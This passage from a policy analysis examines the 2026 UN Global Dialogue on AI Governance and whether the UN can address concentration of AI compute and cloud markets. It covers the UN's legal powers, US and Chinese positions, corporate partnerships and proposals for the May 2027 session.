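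Business groups made some of the same requests. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the African technology industry alliance AfICTA and other business groups, calls inclusive adoption essential and asks for policies that expand access to compute and data. This overlap supports McNeil's view that the UN's agenda suits the suppliers. But it also means the reluctance he attributes to the UN comes partly from the governments he wants to protect, which are asking for investment and have good reason not to deter it.

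Agreement on access is easier because it doesn't require anyone to give up control. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three academics on an international law blog, finds that the Dialogue's participants were divided on human rights and offered little on a forum for dealing with threats to peace and security. It considers universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on that access, the theme that could produce commitments. Governments could use those conditions to address McNeil's concern.

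Since January 2025, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published draft AI policies that describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, according to iAfrica. The three governments want local talent, control over their data and better terms from foreign suppliers. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, told the outlet Rest of World that digital sovereignty in Africa "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains".

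### What the UN has the power to do

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss almost any international problem and recommend what states should do. The Assembly's binding decisions mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as budgets and appointments, so 117 governments could appoint the Panel over American objections but couldn't vote to make Microsoft open its cloud to competitors. The Global Dialogue has even less power. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out that it is not a regulatory body. McNeil concedes that the UN can't pass binding measures to redistribute control.

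The Security Council can bind member states, but only to maintain or restore peace and security, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. It discussed frontier AI on 23 September 2026. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes knowledge with harmful uses easier to obtain. It would be much harder to argue that Amazon's share of the cloud market threatens international peace.

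Non-binding rules can still influence national law. In 1980, the General Assembly adopted a voluntary competition code under which companies should not abuse a dominant position, and UN Trade and Development holds regular meetings of competition experts. Those experts could draft model rules on cloud switching fees or exclusive chip contracts for countries with little experience of competition law to adapt. This wouldn't require a new kind of governance. But the code hasn't prevented concentration in technology in more than 45 years, so another voluntary text would probably have a limited effect.

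The UN can also host negotiations on a treaty, which would bind only the states that joined. A treaty on the right to leave a cloud supplier could be useful even without the United States, because American companies have to follow local law where they do business. A supplier that might ignore a demand from one small country would find it harder to ignore the same demand from sixty, although Washington could threaten those countries with tariffs, as it did Canada. Luxembourg's prime minister said at the Dialogue that states must be ready to set binding rules where voluntary principles fall short. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* also suggests a convention, but on AI and human rights. It proposes a dedicated global fund for compute.

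The UN needs no treaty to change how it buys AI and chooses its partners. It could require suppliers to let it move its data and software, and it could publish the contract terms for governments to copy. But its partnerships are moving in a different direction. On 2 July 2026 the ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and company executives. Brookings lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Brad Smith of Microsoft among them. The commission's priority is to close the divide facing the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

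Those executives know how to build infrastructure, and some of it will reach people who have none, but they also lead companies that hope to sell it. The Manushya Foundation (2026) wants the UN to treat big technology companies as a concentration of power that it must constrain, rather than as partners. A less drastic approach would keep the partnership but bar companies from advising on purchases they could profit from. Chatham House, which favours holding the Dialogue alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good summit, also asks for safeguards against "undue corporate influence".

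### American and Chinese positions

The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, and the United States didn't stop it. The following month, Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS explains that the Trump administration sees international governance as a source of burdensome regulation and Chinese influence. In February 2026 the United States voted against the Panel's appointments.

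The US position hardly changed after the Panel reported. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Hendrix. Kratsios accepted international dialogue the next day but warned that it must not drift towards global governance. The US government, which has the most power over American companies, would therefore strongly oppose a UN plan to take control away from them.

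Washington prefers groups it leads. One is Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories by summer 2026. They include El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue, and Costa Rica. Membership hasn't removed the fear of losing access. Participants at a Brookings meeting in July said that after the US government's hold on Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models.

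China supports a central role for the UN, which requires little of it and earns it goodwill. According to CSIS, Beijing hopes that rules made by consensus will dilute American influence. China also supports the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, for which Zambia spoke at the Dialogue. The group asked for data centres, technology transfer and open models. It also urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law, and China could cite that request against American export controls. Those controls concentrate advanced chips in fewer countries. Lifting them could spread compute across more countries, but it would also help Nvidia sell more, so the chip market could remain as concentrated as before.

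China is also setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and its headquarters will probably be in the same city. Participants at the Brookings meeting noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and described it as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open-weight models.

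The two governments can cooperate when they see a shared danger. Hendrix reports that in late September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a channel for discussing serious security incidents. They are much less likely to agree on market concentration, because each government benefits from having its own powerful AI companies.

### What the UN has said since July

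The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue published their summary on 8 September 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw governments and others beginning to agree. One is that divides in compute, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop and govern AI. The remedies listed are investment, cooperation, capacity-building, knowledge-sharing and access to technology. The list describes what poorer countries lack but doesn't mention the companies that have it, and none of the four areas includes a measure to limit market power.

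As CADE notes, the summary does stress the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as access to it. Costa Rica and the Group of 77 had made the same point, so their argument affected at least the wording.

Two weeks later, Guterres gave his strongest warning yet. He told the General Assembly that governments were losing an extraordinary amount of power to "a handful of private corporations and individuals". Hendrix quotes the speech but doesn't report any proposal to reverse this. At the Dialogue in July, Guterres had made specific requests of companies on other problems, asking them to test their systems for child safety before release and to disclose the carbon, water and land that their systems use. On concentration, he made requests only of governments, asking them to support a capacity-building network and a fund.

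Chatham House had made more concrete proposals in August. Its proposed compute coalitions would shift some control to the countries that pooled their resources. It cites the example of Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners. The coalitions could form without permission from Washington or Beijing, but Chatham House doesn't estimate how much money they would need.

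It also supports Costa Rica's suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which means shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. These standards would help national regulators work together and make it cheaper for a small developer to sell in several countries. They wouldn't help a customer move from Amazon's cloud to another, because they would apply to rules and paperwork instead of software. Large companies would save on compliance too, so the effect on market concentration is hard to predict.

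New York University's Center on International Cooperation has concentrated on how to make the Dialogue work. The center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept. The center expects the next co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas. In November, its *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggested using the Panel's work to guide the consultations and structure of the next meeting. This would put the evidence on concentration before governments again, but it would also carry over the gaps in the Panel's list of responses, unless the Panel's planned brief on governance instruments fills them.

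The second Dialogue is due to meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Participants at the Brookings meeting noted that the General Assembly had so far provided for only that one further session. Governments could use the session to ask the UN's competition experts for model rules on leaving a cloud supplier, or to agree on standard contract terms like those in Barbados. Either step would be modest enough for a forum that works by consensus, and countries could act on the results without waiting for the United States or China to agree.
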